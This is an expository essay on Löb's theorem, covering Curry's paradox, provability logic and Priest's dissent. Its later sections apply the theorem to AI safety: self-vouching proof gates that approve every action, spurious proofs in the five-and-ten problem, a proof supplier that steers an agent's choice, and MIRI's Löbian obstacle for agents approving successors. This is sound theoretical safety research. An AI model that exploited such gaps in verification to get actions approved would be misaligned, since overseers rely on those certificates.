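Both arguments use an assumption twice but count it as used once. In Löb's proof, this is the contraction of □L in line 7. The arguments differ in the second row. To get from "C is true" to what C states, Curry's argument applies the principle "if A is true, then A" to C itself, and the naive view of truth supplies that principle for every sentence. The counterpart for provability would be □L → L, which T is not guaranteed to prove. Löb's proof instead uses D2 and D3 to get from □L to □φ. It has to infer a sentence from its provability only once, when it goes from □φ to φ, and the hypothesis allows that step.

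If T proved □A → A for every sentence A, we would not need D2 or D3. We could use □L → L in the second row and repeat Curry's argument word for word for any φ, so T would prove every sentence. This is the knower paradox from the previous section with a formal predicate in place of an informal one.

### What follows for contradictions and for Henkin's sentence

Let φ be ⊥. The hypothesis of Löb's theorem is then that T proves □⊥ → ⊥, which is another way of writing "⊥ is not provable", or "T is consistent". By the theorem, if T proves that T is consistent, then T proves ⊥. So a consistent T does not prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

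Halbach and Visser quote a remark from 1933, long before Löb's theorem, in which Gödel notes that no system containing arithmetic can prove the whole soundness schema, since proving the instance for a contradiction would amount to proving consistency. Gödel's argument covers only the instance for ⊥, while Löb's theorem shows that T can't prove the instance for any φ that it doesn't prove, including harmless and true ones.

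nLab's *Löb's theorem*, an entry in an online mathematics wiki, presents Löb's result as a generalisation of Gödel's. One can also get it back from Gödel's, though. Suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ, and add ¬φ ("not φ") to T as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that φ is not provable in T. But T proves φ if the enlarged system is inconsistent, because then ¬φ leads to a contradiction. The enlarged system can prove this connection, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, and hence T ⊢ φ.

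Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. T proves H ↔ □H, so it proves □H → H, and by the theorem it proves H. Since H is provable, it is true. The details of the coding don't matter as long as D1 to D3 hold. Halbach and Visser think this robustness is unusual among questions of this kind. If we replace provability with a restricted notion of truth that arithmetic can define, whether T proves the sentence that expresses its own truth depends on the coding and on how we construct the sentence.

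### What the theorem does not forbid

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, summarizes the result in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem* (2008) by saying that a mathematical system "cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent". This is correct if asserting soundness means proving every instance of the schema. It doesn't follow that a system cannot trust its proofs, or that its proofs are untrustworthy, though the sentence is easy to misread that way.

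If T is sound, every instance of the schema is still true, and T proves the instances for its own theorems, since "if φ is provable, then φ" follows from φ. A system that has proved φ can use it in further proofs without first proving that its methods are reliable. But if T does not prove φ, it cannot prove that a proof of φ would be correct.

For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By Löb's theorem, a proof in PA that "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" would yield a proof in PA of the conjecture itself. This holds even though the quoted statement looks like a modest claim about PA, with hardly any number theory in it.

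Yudkowsky's post adds a puzzle that shows how easy it is to read too much into Löb's theorem. The theorem takes us from □φ → φ to φ. The deduction theorem of classical logic turns a derivation of φ from an assumption into a conditional, so apparently T ⊢ (□φ → φ) → φ. This implies that if φ is not provable, then φ holds. Since 2 = 1 is presumably not provable, the argument seems to prove that 2 = 1.

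Löb's theorem requires a *proof* of □φ → φ in T. Suppose we only assume □φ → φ. Lines 1 to 7 never use it, and lines 8 and 9 still follow, but L now depends on the assumption. Line 10 applies D1 to L, and D1 covers only sentences that T proves without extra assumptions, so the argument stops there. T does prove the weaker sentence □(□φ → φ) → □φ, which means that if the conditional is *provable*, then φ is *provable*.

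### Löb's theorem as a law of provability

That last sentence is Löb's theorem, stated inside T. If p stands for an arbitrary sentence, the theorem is □(□p → p) → □p. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Timothy Smiley was the first to state it in this form, in a 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics that did not consider arithmetic.

Logicians have built a logic around this formula, called GL after Gödel and Löb. The language of GL has letters for sentences, the words "and", "or", "not" and "if", and the box. The axioms of GL are the laws of propositional logic, D2, and Löb's formula. Its rules are modus ponens and "from A, infer □A", which corresponds to D1. D3 need not be an axiom, because Dick de Jongh showed how to derive it by substituting "p and □p" for p in Löb's formula.

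The formula □p → p is not a law of GL, and adding it would make GL inconsistent. It would give □⊥ → ⊥, then □(□⊥ → ⊥) by the second rule, then □⊥ by Löb's formula, and finally ⊥ from □⊥ and □⊥ → ⊥.

We can also use GL to construct a Löb sentence for φ without the diagonal lemma. Let B be the sentence □φ → φ. By Löb's formula and D2, T proves that B is provable if and only if φ is. So □B → φ is equivalent to □φ → φ, which is B, and B therefore meets the definition of a Löb sentence for φ. De Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved a general version in 1975. If a self-referential sentence mentions itself only inside a box, it is equivalent in GL to a sentence that doesn't mention itself, and any two solutions are equivalent. Gödel's G is equivalent to "T is consistent", and Henkin's H is equivalent to 0 = 0. The Löb sentence is equivalent to the instance of the soundness schema that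 we were asking about, so we can't escape Löb's theorem by avoiding self-referential sentences.

Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL leaves out no law of provability for PA, including any that might have given PA a useful kind of trust in its proofs. His completeness theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, is that GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences and reading the box as provability in PA. The "only if" half confirms that the laws of GL are correct for PA, and the "if" half was harder to prove. When GL does not prove a formula, the formula is false at the root of some finite tree of points, where □A counts as true at a point if A is true at all the points above it. Solovay found a way to imitate any such tree with arithmetical sentences, so that PA fails to prove the corresponding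 instance of the formula.

Here is an example. Someone who has given up on □p → p might settle for □□p → □p: if PA proves that φ is provable, then φ really is provable. Take a tree with a root and a single point above it, and let p be false at the upper point. Nothing lies above that point, so □p is true there, as is every other sentence that begins with a box. Then □□p is true at the root, but □p is false. So GL does not prove the formula, and by Solovay's theorem there is a φ for which PA does not prove the corresponding sentence. (We can even name one. If φ is ⊥ and PA proved □□⊥ → □⊥, then by Löb's theorem PA would prove □⊥, and a sound PA does not.)

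GL is also useful in practice because a program can decide whether any given formula of GL is a law, even though no program can decide for every arithmetical sentence whether PA proves it. A program can therefore test any new proposal for what PA could prove about its own proofs, provided that the proposal uses only the vocabulary of GL. Proposals that quantify over sentences or compare two proof systems need richer logics.

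### Should Löb's theorem fail too?

On the usual view, Löb's proof is correct and Curry's argument is not. Both use the same logic, so the fault in Curry's argument must lie in its principle about truth, which we have to restrict as Tarski did. Graham Priest argues in Inference that this treats two nearly identical arguments too differently.

Priest objects that the two principles differ in status. People who restrict the principle about truth think that some of its instances are not true. But they accept that all instances of the soundness schema for arithmetic are true, and deny only that they can all be proved. Priest finds this hard to accept. To prove something is to establish it, so "if φ is provable, then φ" seems true by the meaning of "provable". And since the purpose of an axiom system is to capture the truths about its subject, we should expect some axiom system for arithmetic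 to prove the whole schema about itself. If that system is not trivial, Löb's proof must fail in it. Because the proof parallels Curry's argument, the same step, either contraction or modus ponens, should fail in both.

Giving up contraction is more popular, but Priest suspects that arithmetic without it would lose many standard results. He recommends giving up modus ponens instead, because some arithmetics without it lose nothing. The simplest of these merge all the ordinary numbers from some n onwards into a single object. After the merger, an equation or its denial is true if it was true of some of the numbers that were merged. So n = n + 1 is now true, because the two have merged, and n ≠ n + 1 is also true, because they were different before. Everything that was true of the ordinary numbers is still true. Because only finitely many objects are left, a program can work out which sentences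 are true, so these sentences form an axiom system.

The merged arithmetic is inconsistent but not trivial, since 0 = 1 is still simply false (for n of at least 2). "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", as is usual in mathematics, so "if n = n + 1, then 0 = 1" is true because n ≠ n + 1 is true. But n = n + 1 is also true, so modus ponens would give us 0 = 1 and must be given up. Priest reports that arithmetics of this kind prove every instance of the soundness schema, as well as both Gödel's sentence G and its negation. Löb's proof fails in them because it relies on modus ponens from line 3 onwards.

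Priest admits that modus ponens seems so basic that one would expect reasoning to be almost impossible without it, but he replies that these arithmetics still contain all the truths of number theory. When he wrote, nobody knew whether Henkin's sentence is provable in them, so Henkin's question, which began the subject, was open again for these arithmetics.

Zach Weber, a philosopher at the University of Otago, replied to the essay, also in Inference. He agrees that Löb's proof and Curry's argument should be accepted or rejected together, and he thinks both should be rejected. But he points out that the evidence for Priest's remedy depends on modus ponens. The theorem that every arithmetical truth survives the merger is proved by induction, and the last step of the proof uses modus ponens. Priest objects when others use the soundness of arithmetic to show that arithmetic cannot prove its own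 soundness, so by the same standard he should not use modus ponens to show that we can do without it.

Weber's other objection matters more to anyone who relies on formal proofs. The claim that every truth is "provable" in a merged arithmetic means that we can see, from outside the system, that each truth holds in it. It does not mean that a chain of inferences like the eleven lines above leads from axioms to each truth. The soundness schema has a similar problem. A merged arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ", but the natural use of this sentence is to infer φ from the fact that φ is provable, which requires modus ponens, and the system lacks that rule.

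A defender of the usual view can also question Priest's starting point. In Löb's theorem, "provable" means "derivable from the axioms of T", and this definition does not require the result to be true. The system Θ from the first section satisfies D1 to D3 but proves a falsehood, so the soundness schema for Θ has a false instance. Whether the schema is true depends on the axioms, so it is less surprising that proving it should require further assumptions. Priest's argument is stronger for the informal notion of proof, which belongs to no particular system, but the knower paradox already shows that the obvious rules for that notion are jointly inconsistent in classical logic.

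In a second letter in Inference (2022), the philosopher Jonas Becker Arenhart compares the drawbacks of the two views. On the usual view, every proof establishes a truth but some truths have no proof, whereas on Priest's view every arithmetical truth has a proof but so do some falsehoods. Arenhart thinks there is no neutral standpoint from which to call either view correct, and that we should judge each by how useful it is for a given purpose. For a safety guarantee, the usual view is easily the better choice, because a missing proof does far less harm than a proof of a falsehood.

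## Why can a proof system not vouch for its own safety proofs?

Suppose the controller in the chemical plant must now pass its actions through a gate. The gate is a program that approves an action *a* when it finds a proof of Safe(*a*) in a system S, which includes PA. The engineers believe that whatever S proves is true, and it bothers them that S cannot prove this. So they add this belief to S as the soundness schema, which consists of the axiom "if S proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ.

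The new axioms are harmless if "S" in them means the old system and that system is sound. But the engineers want the schema to cover every proof the gate will accept, including proofs that use the new axioms, so they let "S" mean the enlarged system. They can write such axioms because a program that lists axioms can refer to its own code, much as a sentence can refer to its own code number.

### The collapse in five lines

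Let S be the enlarged system and □ provability in it. Pick any action *a*, and let K be the Löb sentence for Safe(*a*).

1. S ⊢ K ↔ (□K → Safe(*a*)), by the diagonal lemma.
2. S ⊢ □K → K, by the soundness schema.
3. S ⊢ □K → Safe(*a*). Given □K, line 2 yields K, and line 1 turns K into □K → Safe(*a*). Using □K a second time yields Safe(*a*). (This is the contraction step.)
4. S ⊢ □K. Line 3 is the right-hand side of line 1, so S proves K, and D1 gives □K.
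5. S ⊢ Safe(*a*), by modus ponens from lines 3 and 4.

The derivation uses no facts about the plant, so it works even for the action that bursts the tank. It also works with "not Safe(*a*)" in place of Safe(*a*), so S proves that every action is both safe and unsafe. Because the gate checks only for proofs of safety, it approves every action.

For a system with the whole schema, the argument needs only D1, not D2 or D3, because line 2 leads straight from □K to K. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, makes the same point about a version that uses Gödel's sentence G. Löb's theorem gives a sharper result but also assumes D2 and D3. A designer might therefore avoid the theorem by choosing an unusual definition of "provable" that violates one of them, but the five-line argument would still work.

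### The knower paradox

The knower paradox, which an earlier section derived for informal proof, is the same collapse. David Kaplan and Richard Montague's 1960 paper offered what Grim, in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, calls a purified form of the surprise examination. In that older puzzle, a teacher announces an exam on a day the students can't know in advance, and the students argue that no day is possible.

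A simple version of the knower paradox uses the sentence "Nobody knows this sentence". If somebody knew it, it would be true, and then nobody would know it. So nobody knows it. But we have just proved this, so we do know it. The argument assumes that what is known is true and that we know what we have proved. The first assumption corresponds to the soundness schema and the second to D1. The five lines above have the same structure, with "if K is provable, then *a* is safe" in place of "not known".

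Montague published a general theorem in 1963. As Petzolt (2008), in *A Paradox Remains*, states it, a theory is inconsistent if it contains three things:

- Robinson arithmetic, a weak part of PA without induction;
- every sentence of the form "if α('D'), then D", where α is some predicate of sentences;
- a rule that leads from D to α('D').

Montague read α as "necessary", but the theorem holds whatever α means. *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* describes his result and the one about knowledge as generalisations of Tarski's theorem that a consistent theory of this kind cannot define truth for its own sentences. So it wouldn't help the engineers to replace "provable in S" with "certified by the safety board". S is inconsistent if it has an axiom "if the board certifies D, then D" for every D, and a rule for inferring that the board certifies whatever S proves.

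Splitting the work between two systems doesn't help either. Suppose that S has the soundness schema for another system T, and T has the soundness schema for S. Now suppose, inside S, that S proves φ. That is a fact about a finite calculation, so T can prove it too. T has the axiom "if S proves φ, then φ", so T proves φ. And S has the axiom "if T proves φ, then φ", so φ follows. S has therefore proved "if S proves φ, then φ" for an arbitrary φ, and the five lines do the rest. (This argument does need counterparts of D2 and D3, because S has to reason about what T can prove.)

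### Adding the soundness of the old system

On the harmless reading, S₀ is the engineers' original system, and S₁ is S₀ plus every sentence of the form "if S₀ proves φ, then φ". If S₀ is sound, all the new axioms are true, so S₁ is sound too. S₁ is also stronger, because it proves that S₀ is consistent.

The five-line argument fails at D1. Let K be equivalent to "if S₀ proves K, then Safe(*a*)". The new axioms give "if S₀ proves K, then K", and line 3 follows as before, so S₁ proves K. But line 4 needs a proof of K in S₀, and the proof we have uses an axiom that S₀ lacks. If K refers to S₁ instead, D1 works but line 2 fails, because S₁ has no soundness schema for itself.

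The two readings are easy to confuse. *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle*, a post on LessWrong, claims that adding the soundness of a logic L to a larger logic as axioms makes the larger logic inconsistent. A commenter correctly replied that this happens only if the added belief is that L *plus this very belief* is sound. The engineers still don't get everything they wanted, because S₁ does not prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. They can go on to S₂, which adds the soundness schema for S₁, and so on, but at every stage the guarantee does not cover the current system. Alan Turing studied such sequences of systems in 1939, and Solomon Feferman later extended the work.

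Going up a level, to a system that assumes the one below is sound, is only safe if the one below is sound. Let Θ be PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". Θ is consistent, but if we add the soundness schema for Θ, the new system proves that Θ is consistent, and therefore that PA is. This contradicts the false axiom, so the new system proves everything.

Many philosophers hold that anyone who accepts a system is thereby committed to its soundness, then to the soundness of the stronger system formed by adding that claim, and so on. If so, the engineers could move to each stronger system without further argument. Halbach suspects that this commitment is a delusion. He thinks people quickly put together an informal proof that the system is sound and forget that they used extra resources, such as a theory of truth.

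Halbach's examples are more worrying than Θ because they look reasonable. One is a theory that adds to PA a truth predicate applying to all sentences of the theory's language, a natural choice for proving that logic preserves truth. This theory proves no false sentence of arithmetic. One can add the statement that everything it proves is true, then add the same statement about the resulting theory, and repeat this any finite number of times. The union of all these theories still proves no false sentence of arithmetic, but adding the statement for the union produces a contradiction. PA doesn't have this problem if one adds only soundness schemas for sentences of arithmetic, because each stage inherits the soundness of the one before. Halbach was still looking for natural theories that fail after many rounds of adding the schema.

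### Rules and conditional tests

The engineers could also add to the original system a rule that infers φ from a proof of □φ, where □ now means provability in S₀. If S₀ is sound, the rule adds no new theorems, because whenever S₀ proves □φ, □φ is true and so a proof of φ exists. The rule resembles the soundness schema but applies only when S₀ has *proved* □φ. It therefore does not allow the step in line 3 above, which used the schema on □K while □K was only an assumption.

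Soundness is again essential. Θ proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that Θ is inconsistent too. With the rule, Θ would also prove the contradiction itself.

A third option keeps the axioms and rules but changes the test. The gate approves *a* if S₀ proves "if S₀ is consistent, then *a* is safe". This is equivalent to searching for a proof of Safe(*a*) in S₀ plus the axiom "S₀ is consistent". If S₀ is sound, that axiom is true, so the gate may approve more than before and its approvals are just as reliable.

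The wording of this test matters a great deal, as an exchange with the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire illustrates. LaVictoire wrote an introduction to Löb's theorem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the mathematical side of AI safety. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced the introduction as an answer to why so many of the institute's papers cite a theorem from 1955. A reader asked whether an AI that can't prove its own decisions reliable might do just as well by proving things *on the assumption* that they are. LaVictoire took this to mean that the AI should use PA plus the assumption that its current system is consistent, and answered that this would be an inconsistent formal system. He warned against building an agent that acts on whatever it can prove by assuming its own deductions are reliable.

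His answer is correct if the assumption covers the system that includes the assumption. Such a system has its own consistency as an axiom, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. (Only one instance of the soundness schema is involved here, the one for a contradiction. This collapse therefore needs all of D1 to D3, unlike the five lines.)

Another reader thought LaVictoire had answered a different question, because the proposal was to leave the system unchanged and act on proofs of "if I am consistent, then this is good". The person who had asked agreed. This conditional test does not make the system inconsistent. The second reader added that it doesn't let an agent increase its proof strength either, which matters when an agent has to approve a successor.

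### The five-and-ten problem

A proof-based agent can also go wrong when its proof system is consistent, or even sound. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, explains this with the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, so it should take the $10.

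The setting has two programs, each of which can refer to the other's code. The universe program returns 5 if the agent takes the $5 and 10 if it takes the $10. The agent program spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes the $5, it gets x, and if it takes the $10, it gets y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

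The search can succeed even though taking the $5 isn't better. To see how, let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it takes the $10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then a long enough search finds a proof of it, and the agent takes the $5.
3. The agent gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10. In classical logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true too.
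5. So if P is provable, then P.

All of this follows from reading the two programs, so the agent's proof system can prove line 5. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

P is a *self-fulfilling sentence*, meaning that finding a proof of it makes it true. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof *spurious*, though it contains no error. The system also proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 10" directly from the universe program. Both conditionals about the $10 are true because the agent doesn't take it. The agent needed to know what *would* happen if it took the $10, and a conditional that is true only because its "if" part is false doesn't provide that information.

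*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* makes the mistake easier to see by reducing the agent's rule to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". A proof that an agent will do something is not a reason for the agent to do it. But such sentences can also be useful. For example, a program might cooperate with another because it can prove that the other will cooperate.

### Which proof comes first

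Demski and Garrabrant admit that the programs in the example are somewhat rigged. Finding a proof can only make this agent take the $5, and it takes the $10 if it finds none. Suppose instead that the agent looks for any proof of what both actions lead to, then takes the action with the better proven outcome. Its choice now depends on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the proof that each bill is worth its face value is very short.

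But spurious proofs can be short too. Suppose the universe program still pays the same amounts but does a long calculation before it pays the $10. The genuine proof has to follow the calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it because it only needs the fact that the agent doesn't take the $10. If the calculation is long enough, the spurious proof is shorter. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (UDT is updateless decision theory, for which some researchers built proof-based agents) adds that such an agent can also be right by accident. If the action with the complicated calculation really pays $0, the agent may still avoid it because of a spurious proof.

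The same post considers an agent that doesn't search for proofs itself. Another program supplies a proof, and the agent checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. The post constructs a supplier that makes the agent choose 5 over 10. The supplier searches for a proof of the sentence X: "if the agent takes action 1 on the proof that this supplier provides, it gets 5, and otherwise it gets at most 5". If X is provable, the supplier finds the proof and hands it over, the agent takes action 1, and X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable. (X has to refer to the supplier's program because a proof can't be long enough to contain a statement about itself written out in full.)

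This case is closer to real engineering than the example of the two bills. People often want formal proofs because a small checker can test each step, so they don't have to trust whoever found the proof. That is a good reason to trust the theorem, but not to let it determine a choice if the supplier can pick theorems that are true *because* the agent will act on them. According to a commenter on *Pitfalls with Proofs*, an agent is vulnerable if it would take a certain action when shown a proof that it takes that action.

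*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that "P is provable" and "the agent finds a proof of P" are different claims. It adds that an agent which searches only for a proof of P, without a time limit, could never take the $10, because it would either take the $5 or run forever. This is a fair criticism of loose versions of the argument. But the search in *Embedded Agency* has a limit, after which the agent takes the $10, and if that limit is high enough, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length shows that the agent finds a proof of P. The order of the search does matter for an agent that acts on the first proof it finds about either action.

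### Proposed repairs

Demski and Garrabrant argue that adding uncertainty, many people's first suggestion because no real agent can be certain what its hardware will do, often changes little. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the usual mistake within that 95%. Without uncertainty, an agent that knows it won't take an action can't calculate the action's expected value, because in standard probability theory that means dividing zero by zero. Uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the result may be absurd. For example, suppose an agent almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will expect going right to be a disaster, because it associates going right with being broken.

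The mistake also occurs in systems that choose actions without using proofs. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes it for an agent that gets its probabilities from a market of betting programs. One of these programs can place absurd bets on what would follow from an action that the agent then does not take. The bets are void, so the program loses no money and can do the same in the next round.

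*Epsilon-exploration* forces the agent to take every action with a small probability, at times it cannot predict, so it learns from experience what the $10 is worth. One way to implement this is to have the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

For the five-and-ten problem, a purely logical form of this rule is enough. The agent first searches for a proof that it will *not* take the $10, and takes the $10 at once if it finds one. Suppose the system proved P. It also proves that taking the $10 pays 10, while P implies that it pays 0, so the system proves that the agent doesn't take the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent finds this proof and takes the $10. The system can prove that too, so it is inconsistent. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove P, and the agent gets its $10.

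However, neither form of the rule suits a plant controller. The logical form never triggers if the system is consistent, but if the system has a flaw, a proof that the controller won't burst the tank would make the controller burst it. Random exploration would occasionally open the wrong valve, and it can also teach the wrong lesson. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a security guard whose interviewer can read the guard's source code. An occasional random theft may go unpunished, so the guard learns that stealing pays, even though the interviewer would reject a guard whose policy was to steal.

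Other proposals change what the agent reasons about. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggests that the agent should ask how a *similar* agent would fare, and uses a counter that goes up with each decision. That could avoid the circularity, since a proof about another agent need not make itself true, but we would then have to explain why the conclusion also applies to the original agent. *A Possible Resolution to Spurious Counterfactuals* argues that the value of an option must not depend on what the agent infers from having chosen it. This seems right, but it doesn't tell us how to calculate the value.

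People take the $10 without difficulty, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what they are doing when they consider an option they know they will reject. That is why the example interests Demski and Garrabrant, who do not predict that future machines will have trouble choosing between two banknotes.

### Certificates for everything, and a correct certificate for a bad choice

The self-vouching gate fails because its system is trivial, meaning that it proves every sentence. The gate therefore has a certificate for every action, and many of the certified sentences are false. Removing the schema, or restricting it to a weaker system that is sound, fixes the problem. An outside observer can also detect the failure, at least in principle, by finding a proof of 0 = 1 in the gate's system.

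No such test would expose the five-and-ten agent. Its system proves no falsehoods, its checker works, and the certificate it acts on is true. A stronger system would not help, since it would still prove P.

The plain gate avoids this second kind of error as long as its system is sound. Safe(*a*) means that the pressure stays below the limit if the controller does *a*. When the gate approves *a* and the controller does it, the "if" part is true, so the pressure stays below the limit. This error becomes possible when the controller compares actions. Suppose it must either keep the plant running or shut it down, and it finds a proof of "if the controller shuts the plant down, the tank bursts". That sentence may be true only because the controller will keep the plant running.

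## What is the Löbian obstacle?

A gate that approves single actions can rely on a sound proof system without proving that the system is sound. But if one of those actions is to build another agent that will approve its own actions, an agent that acts only on proofs must first prove that this successor will behave well. It needs the same proof before rewriting its own code, because the new code will make its later decisions. The Löbian obstacle is that such an agent seems able to prove this only for successors with weaker proof systems.

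Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A *tiling* agent has a decision rule that approves building very similar agents with the same goal, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced their draft, credits two MIRI workshops and the mathematicians Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano with substantial refinements.

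### An agent that builds an agent

The first agent, A1, and its successor, A0, have the same goal G, which any outcome either achieves or fails to achieve, and they reason in the same theory T. Both follow the rule of doing an action b only after finding a proof in T of Good(b), the sentence "if the agent does b, then either G comes about or nothing changes".

Building A0 is itself an action, so A1 needs a proof that it is good. Nate Soares's *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) sets out how far A1 gets:

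1. A1 reads A0's code and sees that A0's motors stay off until its proof checker accepts a proof. So T proves: if A1 builds A0, then for every action b, A0 does b only if T proves Good(b).
2. A1 needs something slightly different: if A1 builds A0, then for every action b, A0 does b only if Good(b) is *true*.
3. T also proves that if A0 does nothing, nothing changes. Together with line 2, this would show that building A0 either achieves G or changes nothing, and A1 could go ahead.

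Line 1 is a fact about a program, and A1 can establish it by inspecting the program. Line 3 is easy to establish. To get from line 1 to line 2, A1 has to infer Good(b) from "T proves Good(b)". This inference requires an instance of the soundness schema for T. By Löb's theorem, T proves that instance only if it also proves Good(b). A1 could therefore vouch for one of A0's actions only if it could prove, without relying on A0's reasoning, that the action is good.

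Yudkowsky and Herreshoff point out the resemblance to Curry's paradox, describing the Löb sentence as a non-paradoxical analogue of the "Santa Claus" sentence, "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists".

### Two registers and a thousand dollars

In a toy example, an agent can write a number into each of two registers. The agent gets $20 if the numbers add up to 8 and their product is 12. It gets nothing if it leaves the registers alone, and it loses $1,000 if it writes any other pair. A0 writes x and y only after finding a proof in T that x + y = 8 and xy = 12.

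A1 has to rule out that A0 writes 3 and 3. A1 can prove that 3 + 3 is not 8, but A0 could still write these numbers if T also proves the false sentence "3 + 3 = 8". A1 therefore has to prove that T does not prove that sentence, which amounts to proving that T is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, T cannot prove this if it is consistent. A1 can't rule out losing $1,000, so it doesn't build A0 and gets nothing.

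A1 could solve the equations itself and write 2 and 6, or run A0's search in advance to see which pair it finds, but then it would have no reason to build A0. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want an agent to be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do. They call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. If A1 can predict every move A0 makes, A0 is hardly smarter than A1. The argument above satisfies the principle because it covers "every action b" without specifying which one A0 will choose.

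A0 can also avoid the problem in the toy example by adding and multiplying the two numbers instead of looking for a proof about them. T proves that any pair that passes this test has sum 8 and product 12, and the proof does not mention provability. A1 can therefore approve this A0 without trusting T's proofs in general. A1 can likewise approve any successor whose method it can verify outright, such as a sorting routine or a fixed test for a safe pressure. The obstacle arises when A0 must be free to use any argument that T can express, including arguments that A1 has not thought of.

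A commenter on the *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* proposed that A1 need only require that A0 take no action without a proof in T that it is safe, and build no agent without the same restriction. This is a good rule, but it repeats line 1. A1 can infer from it which proofs A0 will have found, but still can't prove that their conclusions are true.

### A chain of weaker successors

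A1 can approve A0 if A1's system proves that A0's system is sound. The engineers' systems S₀, S₁ and S₂ were related in this way, because S₁ and S₂ each contained the soundness schema for the system before. A sequence of this kind that starts from T can be written T, T+1, T+2 and so on. An agent that reasons in T+5 can take the step from line 1 to line 2 for a successor that reasons in T+4, which can in turn approve one that reasons in T+3. Five generations after the T+5 agent, the successor reasons in T and cannot approve any agent by this argument.

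An agent that starts above all the finite levels still runs out of levels. Let T+ω be the system that contains the axioms of T+n for every whole number n. An agent at this level can approve a successor at any finite level, such as one million, but its descendants count down from there. The levels continue with T+ω+1, T+ω+2 and so on. Their labels are *ordinals*, numbers that extend counting past the infinite, and an agent at level α can approve only successors at levels below α. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so a higher starting level allows a longer line of successors, but never an endless one. The *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* compares the agent's remaining level to a telomere, the end piece of a chromosome that gets shorter as cells divide.

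An engineer could start at level 10¹⁰⁰ and never reach the bottom, even if the system dropped a level with every small change to its code. This seems hard to fault as a practical stopgap, but it is odd as a model of good reasoning, because the agent must reject a perfectly good copy of itself and accept one with fewer axioms. The system also loses mathematical strength at each step, which is easiest to see at the bottom of the chain.

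### What the step from PA+1 to PA loses

Goodstein sequences, which the logician Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944, give an example of the loss. To build one, we write a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. We then replace every 2 with 3 and subtract 1. Next we write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with 4, subtract 1 again, and so on. Starting from 3, we get 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. If we start from 4, which is 2², the next term is 3³ − 1 = 26. Since 26 is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, the term after that is 2·4² + 2·4 + 2 − 1 = 41, followed by 60, 83 and 109. This sequence also reaches 0, but the number of steps has more than 121 million digits.

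Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0. Replace the current base by ω in each term, so that 4 becomes ω^ω, 26 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, and 41 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base leaves the ordinal as it was, and subtracting 1 lowers it. The ordinals therefore keep falling, and a falling sequence of ordinals has to end. (The same fact makes every chain of successors finite.)

In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. For each starting number, PA proves that the sequence reaches 0, and it even proves that such a proof exists for every starting number. But PA can't pass from "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0" to "for every n, the sequence from n reaches 0". PA+1 seems to allow exactly this step, so an agent that uses PA+1 could prove Goodstein's theorem, while the strongest successor it can approve in the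 chain could not.

The claim about PA+1 needs care. The *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* explains a similar result, about a game in which a player cuts heads off a hydra, by saying that PA+1 knows PA to be consistent. Consistency is not enough. Even the soundness schema is not enough if it consists only of separate axioms for separate sentences, as this argument shows:

- Take any axiom "if PA proves φ, then φ". If PA proves φ, the axiom is a theorem of PA already. If not, it follows from the true sentence "no number codes a proof of φ". The separate axioms therefore add nothing that PA could not get from true sentences of the form "no number passes this test".
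- Suppose that PA and one such sentence together proved Goodstein's theorem. Then PA alone would prove that the following search always ends: run the Goodstein sequence until it reaches 0, or until some number passes the test.
- No number ever passes the test, so the search lasts as long as the sequence does. But Goodstein sequences last longer than any program that PA can prove to halt on every input. PA therefore cannot prove that the search always ends.

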